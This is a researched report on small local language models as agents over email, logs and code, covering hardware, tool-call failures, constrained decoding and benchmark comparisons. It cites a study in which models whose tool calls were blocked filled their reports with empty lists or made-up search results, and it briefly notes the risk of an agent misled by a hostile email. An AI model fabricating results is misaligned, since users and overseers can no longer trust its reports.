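# Small Language Models as Agents over Personal Data: Reliability and Safe Tool Use

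## Small local models, tools and sub-agents

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An AI agent pairs such a model with software that turns some of its output into actions, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. Most agents use a hosted model, a very large one that they reach over the internet and that runs in a company's data centre. Some people would rather use a local model, which runs on their own machine. They want it to read their email, logs and code repositories (folders of source code with their history), use tools, and hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions and tools. A model that fits on a home computer is far smaller than the best hosted ones, so its reliability is in doubt. Reliability also doesn't guarantee safety, because even a model that rarely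 makes mistakes can do harm if it can send mail and reads a message written to mislead it.

### What fits on a home computer

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. No official line separates small models from large ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to serve one person's agent. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) puts the range at 1 to 12 billion, occasionally 20. Here, "small language model" means one that runs on a consumer computer. As of late 2026, such models have up to about 35 billion parameters, though many of the models researchers have tested as agents have fewer than 10 billion.

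Memory limits how large a local model can be. At the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model needs 18 GB for its parameters alone. Quantization stores the parameters at lower precision, which reduces this to 9 GB at 8 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits. Actual files are somewhat larger because people who quantize a model usually leave some parts at higher precision. Quantization also reduces accuracy, more so at fewer bits. Sharma and Mehta think 4-bit and 8-bit models typically still format their output correctly, but correct formatting is little evidence that the model chose the right tool call.

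The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, needs memory too. Everything counts towards it: the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, each email the model has read and its own earlier output. For every token in the window the model keeps intermediate values, and the standard first-order estimate of their size for one session is

memory = 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens

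where the 2 stands for the two sets of values (keys and values) that each head stores. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 such heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per value. Each token costs 131,072 bytes, and a window of 65,536 tokens costs about 8.6 GB, nearly twice the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Many newer designs need much less. Still, several sub-agents with full windows multiply the figure, so a laptop will often have to run them one after another. When a session outgrows its window, the software can replace the earlier parts with a summary, a step known as compaction.

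NVIDIA, which makes most of the graphics cards in question, publishes recommendations for running an agent at home. The last column below is calculated at 4 bits per parameter and excludes the memory needed for the context.

| Hardware | Recommended model | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card with 6–8 GB | Qwen 3.5 4B | 2 GB |
| Graphics card with 12–16 GB | Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B | 4.5 or 6 GB |
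| Graphics card with 24 GB or more | Qwen3.6 27B | 13.5 GB |
| DGX Spark, NVIDIA's large-memory desktop machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.5 GB |

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba and Gemma from Google. "A3B" means that only about 3 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters are used for each token, which makes it fast, though all 35 billion must be in memory. NVIDIA asks for a context window of at least 32,000 tokens and prefers 64,000. The *OpenClaw* documentation from Ollama, a popular program for running local models, recommends at least 64,000.

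The minimum price of hardware for running a personal agent locally has fallen quickly. An earlier version of *Local models*, a guide for OpenClaw, the best-known personal agent, recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or an equivalent rig, at about $30,000, for a comfortable experience. On machines with 8 GiB of memory, OpenClaw's installer now starts with Qwen3.5 4B, a download of about 2.7 GB according to OpenClaw's *Llama Cpp plugin reference*. But the current edition of *Local models* warns that meeting these minimums does not guarantee that a model will fit or run quickly, and that a model which answers a short prompt may still fail at a full agent task. The journalist Ahmed (2026), in *Setting up OpenClaw isn't as straightforward*, found setup on modest hardware harder than its online reputation suggested.

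### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, and the two take turns:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The harness builds a prompt out of its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the request.
3. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments.
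4. The harness parses the call, checks it against the tool's schema and any permission rules, and executes the function.
5. The harness adds the result to the prompt.
6. The model runs again on the longer prompt, until it outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

A schema formally describes a tool by giving its name, its fields and the type of value each field accepts. If a mail search takes text and a date, a valid call might read `{"name": "search_mail", "arguments": {"query": "backup", "since": "2026-12-04"}}`. The model outputs that line and ordinary code searches the mailbox, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly.

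*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to ReAct, a 2023 framework in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each action and then sees the outcome. Unlike planning everything in advance, this lets the model change its next step after a surprising result. If the mail search returns nothing, the model can try the hosting company's name instead. Errors can also carry forward, because whatever enters the prompt at step 5, right or wrong, becomes part of the input to every later step.

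On a home computer, the loop usually involves two programs. A model server, such as Ollama or llama.cpp, loads the model and answers requests at an address on the same machine, and the agent program sends its prompts to that address. Hugging Face hosts most openly downloadable models, and its *Hub documentation* has instructions for starting the server with a Gemma 4 model and connecting an agent to it. Because the two programs are separate, an owner can replace the model and restrict the tools independently.

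### Harness and orchestrator

In this report, "harness" always means the code that builds prompts, parses and runs tool calls, stores memory and enforces limits. A language model does none of this, so it can't be the harness. People who ask whether a small model can "be the harness" usually mean whether it can be the orchestrator, which here always means the model that splits a request into parts, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines the results.

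Improving the model is a different job from improving the harness. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes agent software, kept the model the same and changed only the harness. The share of tasks completed on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. So the harness may partly explain a small model's disappointing result, or contribute a lot to a good one.

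A system can also do without an orchestrating model. Belcak and colleagues distinguish "language model agency", where a model directs the tool calls, from "code agency", where a fixed program directs everything and calls models only for particular jobs, such as summarising a message. Code agency is more predictable but less flexible, because it handles only the requests its programmer foresaw. Language model agency offers that flexibility only if the orchestrator delegates. Zhu and colleagues describe developers running into "pseudo-orchestration", in which the orchestrator does most of the reasoning in its own session and never produces a plan that anyone could check.

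### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the personal agent that people most often run at home. It is a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name, and a non-profit foundation now looks after it. Users write to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or a similar service, and a background program called the gateway passes their messages to it. Zhu and colleagues report that within weeks of its release, hundreds of thousands of people were connecting OpenClaw to their email, calendars and files.

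Excitement about OpenClaw has since cooled. In TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026), Julio Franco attributes this to rivals such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork, which took over the idea. The people who stayed mostly use OpenClaw for routine chores, such as watching an inbox and sending an alert only when something matters, or scanning a network on a schedule and sending back a summary. These jobs look simple enough that a small model might manage them.

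OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, but the model it uses often doesn't. The version 2.0 installer looks for access the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude login or a model in Ollama. Someone who says they run OpenClaw locally may therefore mean only the harness, with every prompt still going to a hosted model. Franco also notes that version 2.0 leaves sandboxing off by default. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits a program to the files and network addresses it has permission to use. Without one, the agent's commands run with the same access as OpenClaw itself.

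### The case for a small model

Privacy is the reason people give most readily for running a model locally. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* explains that files and prompts given to a hosted agent, such as ChatGPT Work or Microsoft Copilot, pass through servers that the user doesn't control. A local model removes that transfer, but a tool can still send the same data somewhere else. A local model also works without a connection. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, November 2026) describes an open model from the American company Thinking Machines that programmed a flight simulator on a laptop during a flight. Small models also use fewer resources. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model involves a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay, energy and computation of running one with 70 to 175 billion. Someone who already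 owns the laptop pays mostly for electricity.

Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that small models are good enough for most of what agents ask of a language model. They say an agent uses only a narrow range of a model's abilities, because its prompts confine the model to a few tasks that recur with little variation, such as extracting a date, filling in a form or choosing one of six functions. The code that reads the model's output accepts only one exact format, so the ability to write in many formats is unnecessary, and even an occasional use of the wrong one is a failure. A developer can cheaply fine-tune a small model (train it further on examples of the task) to use the required format. They also point to xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the leading hosted models of 2024, at tool calling.

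Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model can match a larger one of the same generation on narrow tasks, even if the larger model understands language better. They give three reasons: fine-tuning can close the gap on a given task, it is practical to let a small model reason for longer, and agents break complicated problems into pieces too simple for the larger model's advantage to show. The fine-tuning argument is weaker for home users than for companies. As a rule of thumb, they suggest fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 logged examples, and one person's agent would take a long time to produce that many. Most home users will depend on whatever tool training the model's maker supplied.

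The third answer depends on something having already broken the problem up. Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated the share of model calls that specialised small models could reliably handle: 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. They based these estimates on reading how each agent works, not on swapping the models and counting failures. They reserved large models for adaptive planning, debugging, multi-step reasoning, keeping track of context over time, and recovery from unexpected errors, which are roughly the tasks of an orchestrator. When a model directs the system, they suggest a large model at the top with small ones beneath it, and they propose small models throughout only where code is in charge. Their argument therefore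 gives decent support to using a small sub-agent to search mail, but rather little to having a small model run the whole operation.

Sharma and Mehta propose a similar division of labour, using a small model by default and passing a request to a large one when the small model is uncertain or its output fails a check. They expect large models to remain better at tasks such as complex code repair across big repositories and safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions. Their survey includes a table of placeholder values, for readers to replace with their own measurements, so it isn't evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model with enforced schemas outperforms a large one, as the table shows.

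### A failed backup

One example will serve throughout. A 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop acts as orchestrator and directs three sub-agents, one for mail, one for logs and one for a code repository. All four can be sessions of the same model. The user types: "Find out why last night's backup failed, check whether the hosting company wrote about it, and open an issue." An issue is an entry in a project's public or shared list of problems. The system has eight tools:

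| Tool | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| search_mail | Lists messages that match a query | Nothing |
| read_mail | Returns the text of a message | Nothing |
| draft_reply | Saves a reply without sending it | The drafts folder |
| send_mail | Sends a message | Cannot be undone once the message leaves |
| read_log | Returns part of a log file | Nothing |
| read_repo | Returns files from the repository | Nothing |
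| open_issue | Creates an issue | The project's list, for everyone who can see it |
| run_command | Runs a command on the laptop | Potentially anything |

Suppose everything goes well. The log sub-agent calls read_log and reports that the upload stopped at 02:14 because the server refused the connection. The mail sub-agent calls search_mail, finds a notice from the hosting company, opens it with read_mail and reports that maintenance began at 02:00. The repository sub-agent calls read_repo to see when the backup script runs and whether it retries, then calls open_issue with the cause and the evidence. The orchestrator tells the user what happened.

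Even this short, error-free run takes five tool calls and three handovers. If the sub-agents work in turn, the model must produce at least twelve outputs: two in the log session, three each in the mail and repository sessions, and four from the orchestrator (one for each assignment and one for the final answer). Only the open_issue call changes anything. The agent doesn't need to draft or send a reply, or use run_command, to fulfil the request. NVIDIA recommends larger models for that kind of access when the job is installing and debugging software.

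## How a small model makes a tool call, and how the call fails

In the backup example, a model has more chances to make a mistake when calling open_issue than when searching mail, because open_issue takes several fields of different types.

### From schema to result

Suppose open_issue requires a title, a body and a list of labels. The harness puts this schema in the repository sub-agent's prompt:

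```json
{"name": "open_issue",
 "description": "Create an issue in the project's list",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "title": {"type": "string"},
     "body": {"type": "string"},
     "labels": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}},
   "required": ["title", "body", "labels"]}}
```

If all goes well, the model outputs:

```json
{"name": "open_issue",
 "arguments": {
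   "title": "Backup failed at 02:14",
   "body": "The server refused the connection during maintenance.",
   "labels": ["backup"]}}
```

Both are in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Most models also output a marker before and after a call, to separate it from a reply to the user. The parser searches the output for these markers. The markers differ between model families, so a parser with the wrong settings can miss a valid call.

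Once the parser has found a call, a validator compares it with the schema. It checks that a tool of that name exists, that all three fields are present and that the labels form a list. If the call passes, the harness creates the issue. Otherwise, the harness refuses the call and runs the model again with the refused call and an error message in its prompt. The validator doesn't check whether the contents are true, so an issue that blames the wrong server would pass.

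### Five ways a call fails

| Failure | Sample output | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| No call | `The backup failed at 02:14 because of maintenance.` | Shows the text as the final answer. No issue exists. |
| Malformed call | `{"name": "open_issue", "arguments": {"labels": ["backup"]]}}` | Cannot parse the call, because the list closes twice. |
| Call written into the reply | `I'll open an issue: {"name": "open_issue", ...}` | Finds no marker and shows the text to the user. |
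| Right values in wrong fields | `{"title": "Backup failed", "description": "The server refused the connection.", "labels": "backup"}` | Refuses the call: there is no body, and the labels are not a list. |
| Repeated call | The refused call again, unchanged | Refuses it again, until a step limit ends the run. |

A well-formed call that the model should never have made is a separate problem.

A failed tool call can be nearly correct. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 final messages from a model's runs. In 27 of them, the model had written a complete tool call as ordinary text. None of the 27 was valid JSON, and 24 had the same fault, closing the last item of a list twice. One call failed only in how it was delivered, since its claims were true and its reference to a result from the run was genuine.

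They also found calls with the right values in the wrong places. One model, which had to recommend a database change, put the database command in the field for the kind of change, labeled its rationale "reason" instead of "rationale", and supplied a single piece of evidence where the schema required a list. The server reported three missing fields, although the call contained all three values. The model sent the call in the same form four times.

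### Does a model need 14 billion parameters?

Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, report results that suggest a minimum model size. Their system of three agents reads an invoice, queries a database and updates it. They gave it 1,980 synthetic tasks, half of them involving images, and ran the downloadable models at 4 bits per parameter. The Qwen2.5 models in the table date from 2024. The last two columns come from adding up the paper's published error counts.

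| Model | Tasks completed | Failed tasks | Failures to invoke a tool properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.9% | 1,704 | 1,644 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 845 | 821 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.6% | 67 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 97 | 97 |

At every model size, nearly all failures were failures to invoke a tool, a category that includes malformed calls. Huang and colleagues read 200 such cases from three of the weaker models. In about 68%, the model had answered in prose, for instance by stating a payment amount without querying the database. In the other 32%, it had tried to make a call but got the tool's name, the JSON or the fields wrong. The 7B model also tended to loop without making progress, taking 20.7 steps per task where the 14B model took 8.6. Huang and colleagues conclude that 14 billion parameters is the practical minimum, and that anything smaller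 needs extra checks and automatic retries.

Size doesn't explain all of the results, though. The 72B model did worse than the 32B one. Functionary, a family of models trained to call functions, scored 7.5% at 8 billion parameters and 53.2% at 70 billion, which was slightly below Qwen's 7B model.

Bozoğlan and colleagues used LibreDB Studio, an open-source program for querying databases, to test whether a model must be a minimum size to use tools. The program's agent runs read-only queries and files a report, in which every claim must cite a result from the same run. Over eleven days they ran the agent 8,199 times, with 39 downloadable models and one hosted model. Of the 2,100 failed runs in which the agent had tools and the log identified the model, 1,590 (75.7%) contained at least one tool call. If small models couldn't use tools, most of those runs should have contained none.

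The largest group of failures, 36.2%, consisted of runs that used tools and stayed within the time limit but never submitted an acceptable result. Runs with no tool call made up 17.3%, or 24.3% counting those that also ran out of time. Bozoğlan and colleagues acknowledge that the order of these groups could easily change with a different set of models, but the 75.7% majority held in 99.7% of their resamples of the models. Of the 14,008 calls the server refused, 69.3% were to the tool that files the report.

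Their scores for individual models don't rise steadily with size:

| Model | Runs passed, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 12 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30 |

A 4B model passed all 30 runs and a 14B model passed 12. This shows that a 14B model isn't automatically safe, but I would not put much weight on the exact gap. The 30 runs cover six kinds of task, with one request repeated five times for each, and one of the six involves no tools. Each score also comes from the model's best single session, and the 14B model had fewer chances at a good session because it had only 30 runs in all, compared with 73 for the 4B model. Two entries that may be the same 1.7B model scored 12 and 0.

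The study has other limits. It covered only read-only work on one machine, with one small sample database of employees and salaries. The authors contribute to the program they evaluated. They ran some models 3 times and others up to 629 times, giving more runs to those that seemed close to working.

A fault in the set-up may also have distorted the scores. With no limit set, Ollama gave each model its full advertised context window. One 12B model that takes up 7.1 GB on disk occupied 51 GB of a laptop's 64 GB of memory. Without a cap, a 3B model failed all five planning runs by hitting the 90-second limit. With its window capped at 32,768 tokens, it passed all five. An ordinary log shows only a timeout, so the fault looks the same as a model being too weak for the task. Bozoğlan and colleagues collected their main results before they set the cap, so the scores probably understate some models'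 abilities, especially those with large windows. The only reliable check they found was the model server's list of loaded models and their context sizes.

Their best evidence against a fixed minimum comes from repairing five faults in the server and rerunning six models, with the same prompts, on tasks those models had been failing. All six improved, by 6 to 21 runs out of 30 (one had only 28 valid runs). Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10 to 24, and Cogito 8B from 0 to 21. Some of the improvement is not due to the repairs, because they had picked cases with low scores, which tend to rise on a second attempt anyway, and three of the earlier scores pooled runs from different days and settings. Still, Cogito's rise is hard to explain by chance alone.

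The two studies also disagree less than their headline results suggest. Of the 3B model's 1,704 failures in the invoice tasks, 1,672 were at the database update, the last tool in the sequence, and 1,637 of those were failures to invoke it properly. The model almost never failed to start the earlier tools. Apparently it read the invoice, queried the database and then left out the final call. By the database study's definitions, most of those runs would count as having used a tool. The 7B model differed in that 369 of its failures were at the first tool.

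### Newer models and a different way of counting

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models, several of them current in 2026, and found the opposite order of failures. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in fields such as finance and medicine, 750 of which require a tool. The tools return invented values that contradict what a model is likely to remember, so an answer from memory is easy to spot. For every model but one, the most common failure was failing to call the tool, which happened on 11.8% to 28.5% of the questions that required it. Ignoring the result or inventing extra data was usually much rarer.

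Part of the disagreement is about how to count failed calls. Each of Soni's tasks is a single question. If the harness doesn't execute the model's call, the model gets no error message or second try, and the run counts as skipping the tool. Soni also counts a call written into the reply as a skip, whereas Bozoğlan and colleagues blame the software that didn't recognise it. In Soni's results, a 7B Mistral model completed no calls, possibly in part because of the parser.

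Skipped tool calls are still a problem for someone choosing a model today. Qwen3.5 9B, which NVIDIA recommends for a mid-range graphics card, skipped the tool on 26.5% of the questions that needed one and handled 70.0% correctly from call to answer. Qwen3.6 27B handled 79.3% correctly, a modest gain for three times the parameters and level with the hosted Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen2.5 32B, which is two generations older, beat both Qwen models with 82.7%.

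Newer models seem to have improved on longer tasks. *AgentFlux* (Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested several local models on 50 tasks with a set of 12 file tools. GPT-5 judged what share of the necessary tool results each model obtained. Qwen2.5 7B scored 16.0% and Qwen3 8B scored 34.2%, or 52.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning models took 10 to 20 times as long on a consumer graphics card. GPT-5-mini, a small hosted model, scored 88.4%.

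These results suggest that, within one family and generation, larger models usually make fewer mistakes in calling tools, and that very small models do badly almost everywhere. In the database study, no model below 3 billion parameters passed more than 16 of 30 runs. The results don't support 14 billion parameters, or any other number, as a general minimum. A 9B model from 2026, with software that suits it, can make the calls in the backup example, but it will miss some, and the harness has to allow for that.

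### Why a small model repeats a refused call

Most harnesses respond to a refused call by leaving it in the prompt and adding the error message after it. This ought to help, since the error is accurate and often says what to fix. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that with very small models it does the reverse. The measurement compares the probability of the failed call before and after the harness records the failure:

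G = log P(call | prompt before the attempt) − log P(call | prompt after the failure)

A positive G means that the record made the same call less likely. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and G was negative for all of them. On average, the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8. When the models chose between four candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

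Most of the harm from a failed call comes from having its text in the prompt, where the model tends to copy it. Gumaan tested whether the problem was instead that small models don't understand error messages, by replacing the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The failed call still became much more likely, and this accounted for 83% of the effect. The wording of the error made almost no difference, since a bare category name and a long explanation with a corrective hint had about the same effect. Quoting the failed call inside the error made things slightly worse.

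Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks with different ways of handling a failure:

| After a failed call, the harness… | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the call and the error (standard) | 42% | 31% |
| does the same, with a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| deletes both and tries again | 33% | 80% |
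| replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| keeps both and blocks the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed call caused the most repetition. It restored the same prompt that had led to the mistake, and because this model always chose the most probable next token, it made the same mistake again. Choosing tokens with some randomness would help. Blocking the exact call stopped most loops but didn't raise the number of tasks solved. In one case the model kept making the wrong call but began adding pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of tasks solved, but the drop in repetition was within the noise, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why the instruction helped.

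Nobody has measured this on a 9-billion-parameter model. The effect shrank with size within each family, but Gumaan warns against extrapolating, because the estimated size at which it disappears ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which model one leaves out. The larger models in the database study did something similar, repeating the same wrong arrangement of fields, but only one pair of the captured calls matched character for character. Replacing a failed call with a short description takes almost no effort, so it seems worth trying on a larger model, though it can hide a detail that the model needs to correct itself.

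### Forcing the output to fit the schema

A harness can rule out malformed calls with constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. For example, after writing the name of the labels field, the model can only open a list.

Constrained decoding helps more when the model often got the format wrong without it. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test, compares a model's calls with the expected ones. *XGrammar-2* (2026), written by the developers of a constrained-decoding program, reports that the program raised the share of correct calls on this test from 33.1% to 77.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 59.5% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain came from calls that had previously been unreadable. *Inference for Reasoning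 Models* (2026) used a later version of the test, on which the Llama and Mistral models already produced well-formed calls, and the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

A call that fits the schema can still be useless. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. With constrained decoding, every output fitted its schema. One task required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, which the schema allowed. Llama 3.2 1B produced both, but the body of its email contained only the numbers one to five.

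Constraints can make a model less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave Qwen2.5 1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. The model made 91.5% of the calls correctly when the prompt merely asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. All the calls were valid in both conditions, so a validator would not have caught the errors. Almost all of them were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray argues that a small model has little capacity to spare for solving a problem and formatting the answer at once. The calendar test doesn't settle that, because the model had to write the same object in both conditions. In Ray's wider tests, however, a 1.7B model that was bad at JSON became more accurate under constraint.

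Constraints seem to reduce accuracy less in a larger model. In *STAGE* (2026), a paper on turning source text into JSON, they raised the share of Qwen3 4B's outputs that fit the schema by three points but lowered the accuracy of the values by two points. Training on the task raised that accuracy by 22 points. Ray recommends letting the model work freely and applying the strict format afterwards.

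The order matters even more when a sub-agent has to report in a fixed format. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six downloadable models tools and a schema for the final answer. The schema stopped all six from calling tools, which they did reliably without it. One of the six was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest model on NVIDIA's list for home use. The calls failed because the server applied the answer's schema to everything the model wrote. In the Qwen models, a tool call begins with an angle bracket, which that schema doesn't allow. Instructing the models to use a tool made no difference, nor did further training.

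In the backup example, the mail sub-agent couldn't search the mailbox but would still return a correctly formatted report. Li and colleagues saw models fill such reports with empty lists or made-up search results. Running the tools first and applying the schema in a second pass restored the calls in all their tests, but required one extra run of the model. They tried each condition only five times per model, but a few trials are enough to confirm a mechanism that makes the call impossible.

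### Accepting calls that are nearly right

The software can also be changed to accept some malformed calls, as most of the repairs by Bozoğlan and colleagues did. If a call lacks exactly one required field and has exactly one unknown field, the server now treats the unknown field as the missing one, misnamed. It also accepts a single item where the schema requires a list of one. In the sample above, these two rules would turn "description" into the body and put "backup" in a list, and the call would go through.

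Another repair corrected a misleading error message. One tool required a field called "presentation", but if a model put that field in a call to a neighbouring tool, the error message instructed it to delete the field, which was part of the right answer. The error message now gives the field's correct location. These faults went unnoticed for ten days because the logs recorded why the server refused a call but not what the model had written.

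The most obvious repair, recognising calls written into the reply, did little by itself. In four separate tests it changed the score by +1, 0, 0 and −1. Being lenient also involves guessing what the model meant. Wrong guesses were acceptable for the database agent because it only read data, but a wrong guess about a recipient in send_mail would be much worse. It seems sensible to be lenient with read_log and strict with any tool that sends or changes something.

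### Fewer tools, or training for particular ones

Every tool adds its description to the prompt, and a small model has to choose among them all. When Kadekodi and colleagues added tools from two office applications to the 12 file tools, for a total of 30, the descriptions took up 9,800 tokens and the tasks only 3,000 to 4,000. Qwen2.5 7B's score on the same file tasks fell from 16.0% to 10.4%. The score returned to 16.0% when the model first chose an application and then saw only that application's tools. Dividing the backup job between sub-agents has the same benefit, because the mail sub-agent needs only search_mail and read_mail.

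A shorter list helps because choosing the tool is harder for this model than filling in its fields. Kadekodi and colleagues let GPT-5-mini choose each tool while Qwen2.5 7B wrote the arguments, and the score rose from 16.0% to 60.8%. With the jobs swapped it reached only 28.8%. (Bozoğlan and colleagues cite this result the wrong way round.)

The other approach is to train the model on the tools it will use. TinyAgent, a system from 2024, trained its model on examples that included wrong choices. It also searched for the tools relevant to each request and left the rest out of the prompt. Kadekodi and colleagues trained separate add-ons to the model, one for choosing a tool and one for each tool's arguments, using 1,000 example requests per tool written by GPT-5-mini. On the file tasks, ordinary training with the same examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 16% to 39%, and the separate add-ons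 raised it to 61.5%.

General training in tool calling carried over poorly to new tools. xLAM-2-8B, the small model that Belcak and colleagues cite for beating GPT-4o at tool calling, scored 15.8% on the file tasks. ToolACE-8B, another model trained to call tools, scored 45.4% on files and 3.4% on the note-taking application Notion.

Training for particular tools must be repeated when the tools change. Each new tool needs its own add-on and a retrained selector, which takes up to ten hours. Kadekodi and colleagues consider this practical because established applications rarely gain new tools, but someone who keeps adding tools to a personal agent would have to retrain often. They also left out tasks that write anything, so their results provide little evidence about a call like open_issue.

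## Which steps a small model can take, and when it should not act

A valid tool call can still be a mistake. For example, a search can run without an error and return the wrong messages. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hosted models on 206 tasks involving a mailbox, a calendar and contacts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its 1,170 calls ran without an error. Some tasks seemed to need tools or accounts that the agents lacked, but excluding those tasks lowered its score to 28.3%.

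### Five kinds of decision

Picking the right message and planning the job are separate decisions, and a model may get only one of them right. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) measured five kinds of decision separately in Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system. The last column of the table below gives the nearest equivalent of each in the backup example.

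| Decision | In the home | In the backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | Is it an immediate command, a question about the set-up, a standing rule or something else? | Is it a question to answer or a job to do? |
| Choose an action | One of ten labels, such as "create an automation" | Search the mail or read a log? |
| Name the exact target | Which device, and with what setting? | Which message, recipient or repository? |
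| Plan | Which agents to set up, with which devices and schedules | Which sub-agent does what |
| Write code | The Python program for each agent | A command for run_command |

The 280 test cases came from two real installations, a household and an office. Nine models answered each case once. The seven local models ran at 4 bits per parameter on NVIDIA's DGX Spark. For the first two kinds of decision, the model had to give the exact label. When naming targets, it had to produce the right set of actions with no extras. A plan had to use the real device names, and code had to compile and contain the required functions, though nobody ran it at this stage.

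| Model | Classify (36 cases) | Choose action (28) | Name target (116) | Plan (50) | Write code (50) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50% | 71% | 34% | 8% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61% | 79% | 62% | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92% | 93% | 51% | 52% | 38% | 58% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 83% | 89% | 56% | 46% | 34% | 57% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 92% | 96% | 82% | 50% | 80% | 79% |
| Gemma4 12B | 86% | 89% | 96% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
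| Gemma4 26B | 92% | 96% | 95% | 88% | 80% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 81% | 93% | 93% | 82% | 94% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 94% | 93% | 99% | 84% | 100% | 95% |

A 4-billion-parameter model can sort requests about as well as a hosted model. Planning and naming targets require a larger model, and no local model matched the hosted ones at writing code.

Kasnesis and colleagues then compared Gemma4 26B, the best local model overall, with each hosted model case by case. The test uses only the cases where one model succeeded and the other failed, because the rest don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any of these cases. In code writing, Claude Sonnet 5 won all ten. The probability of such a one-sided result between equal models is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002 (the 2 allows for either model winning all ten). The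 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 won eight and lost one, and the probability of a result at least that one-sided is 0.039. At the other four kinds of decision, neither hosted model differed significantly from Gemma4 26B.

Only the result against Sonnet is strong, because one of ten comparisons is fairly likely to reach p = 0.039 by chance. The other differences were not significant, but this does not mean the models are equal. In naming targets, Sonnet did better in all five cases where it and Gemma4 26B differed (p = 0.062), and a larger test might well have confirmed the gap.

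Gemma4 26B's weakness in code was also narrow. It matched the hosted models on tasks that needed only ordinary Python, and most of its shortfall came from tasks that used a few of Wactorz's own functions, which break common programming conventions. Each of these groups has only three to seven cases, but the results suggest that a local model would have less trouble with a familiar shell command than with an unusual programming interface.

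Larger models sometimes did worse. Qwen3.5 4B scored 11 points below the 2B model at naming targets. Haiku came below five of the seven local models at classifying requests. Gemma4 12B beat the 26B model at code, but only by two cases in 50. Sonnet did badly on five requests for automations that the building couldn't support, turning down just one of them, while Gemma4 26B turned down four. (The paper's text says Sonnet made a plan for 20% of these requests, but its totals only add up if 20% is the share it refused.)

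### Acting when there is nothing to act on

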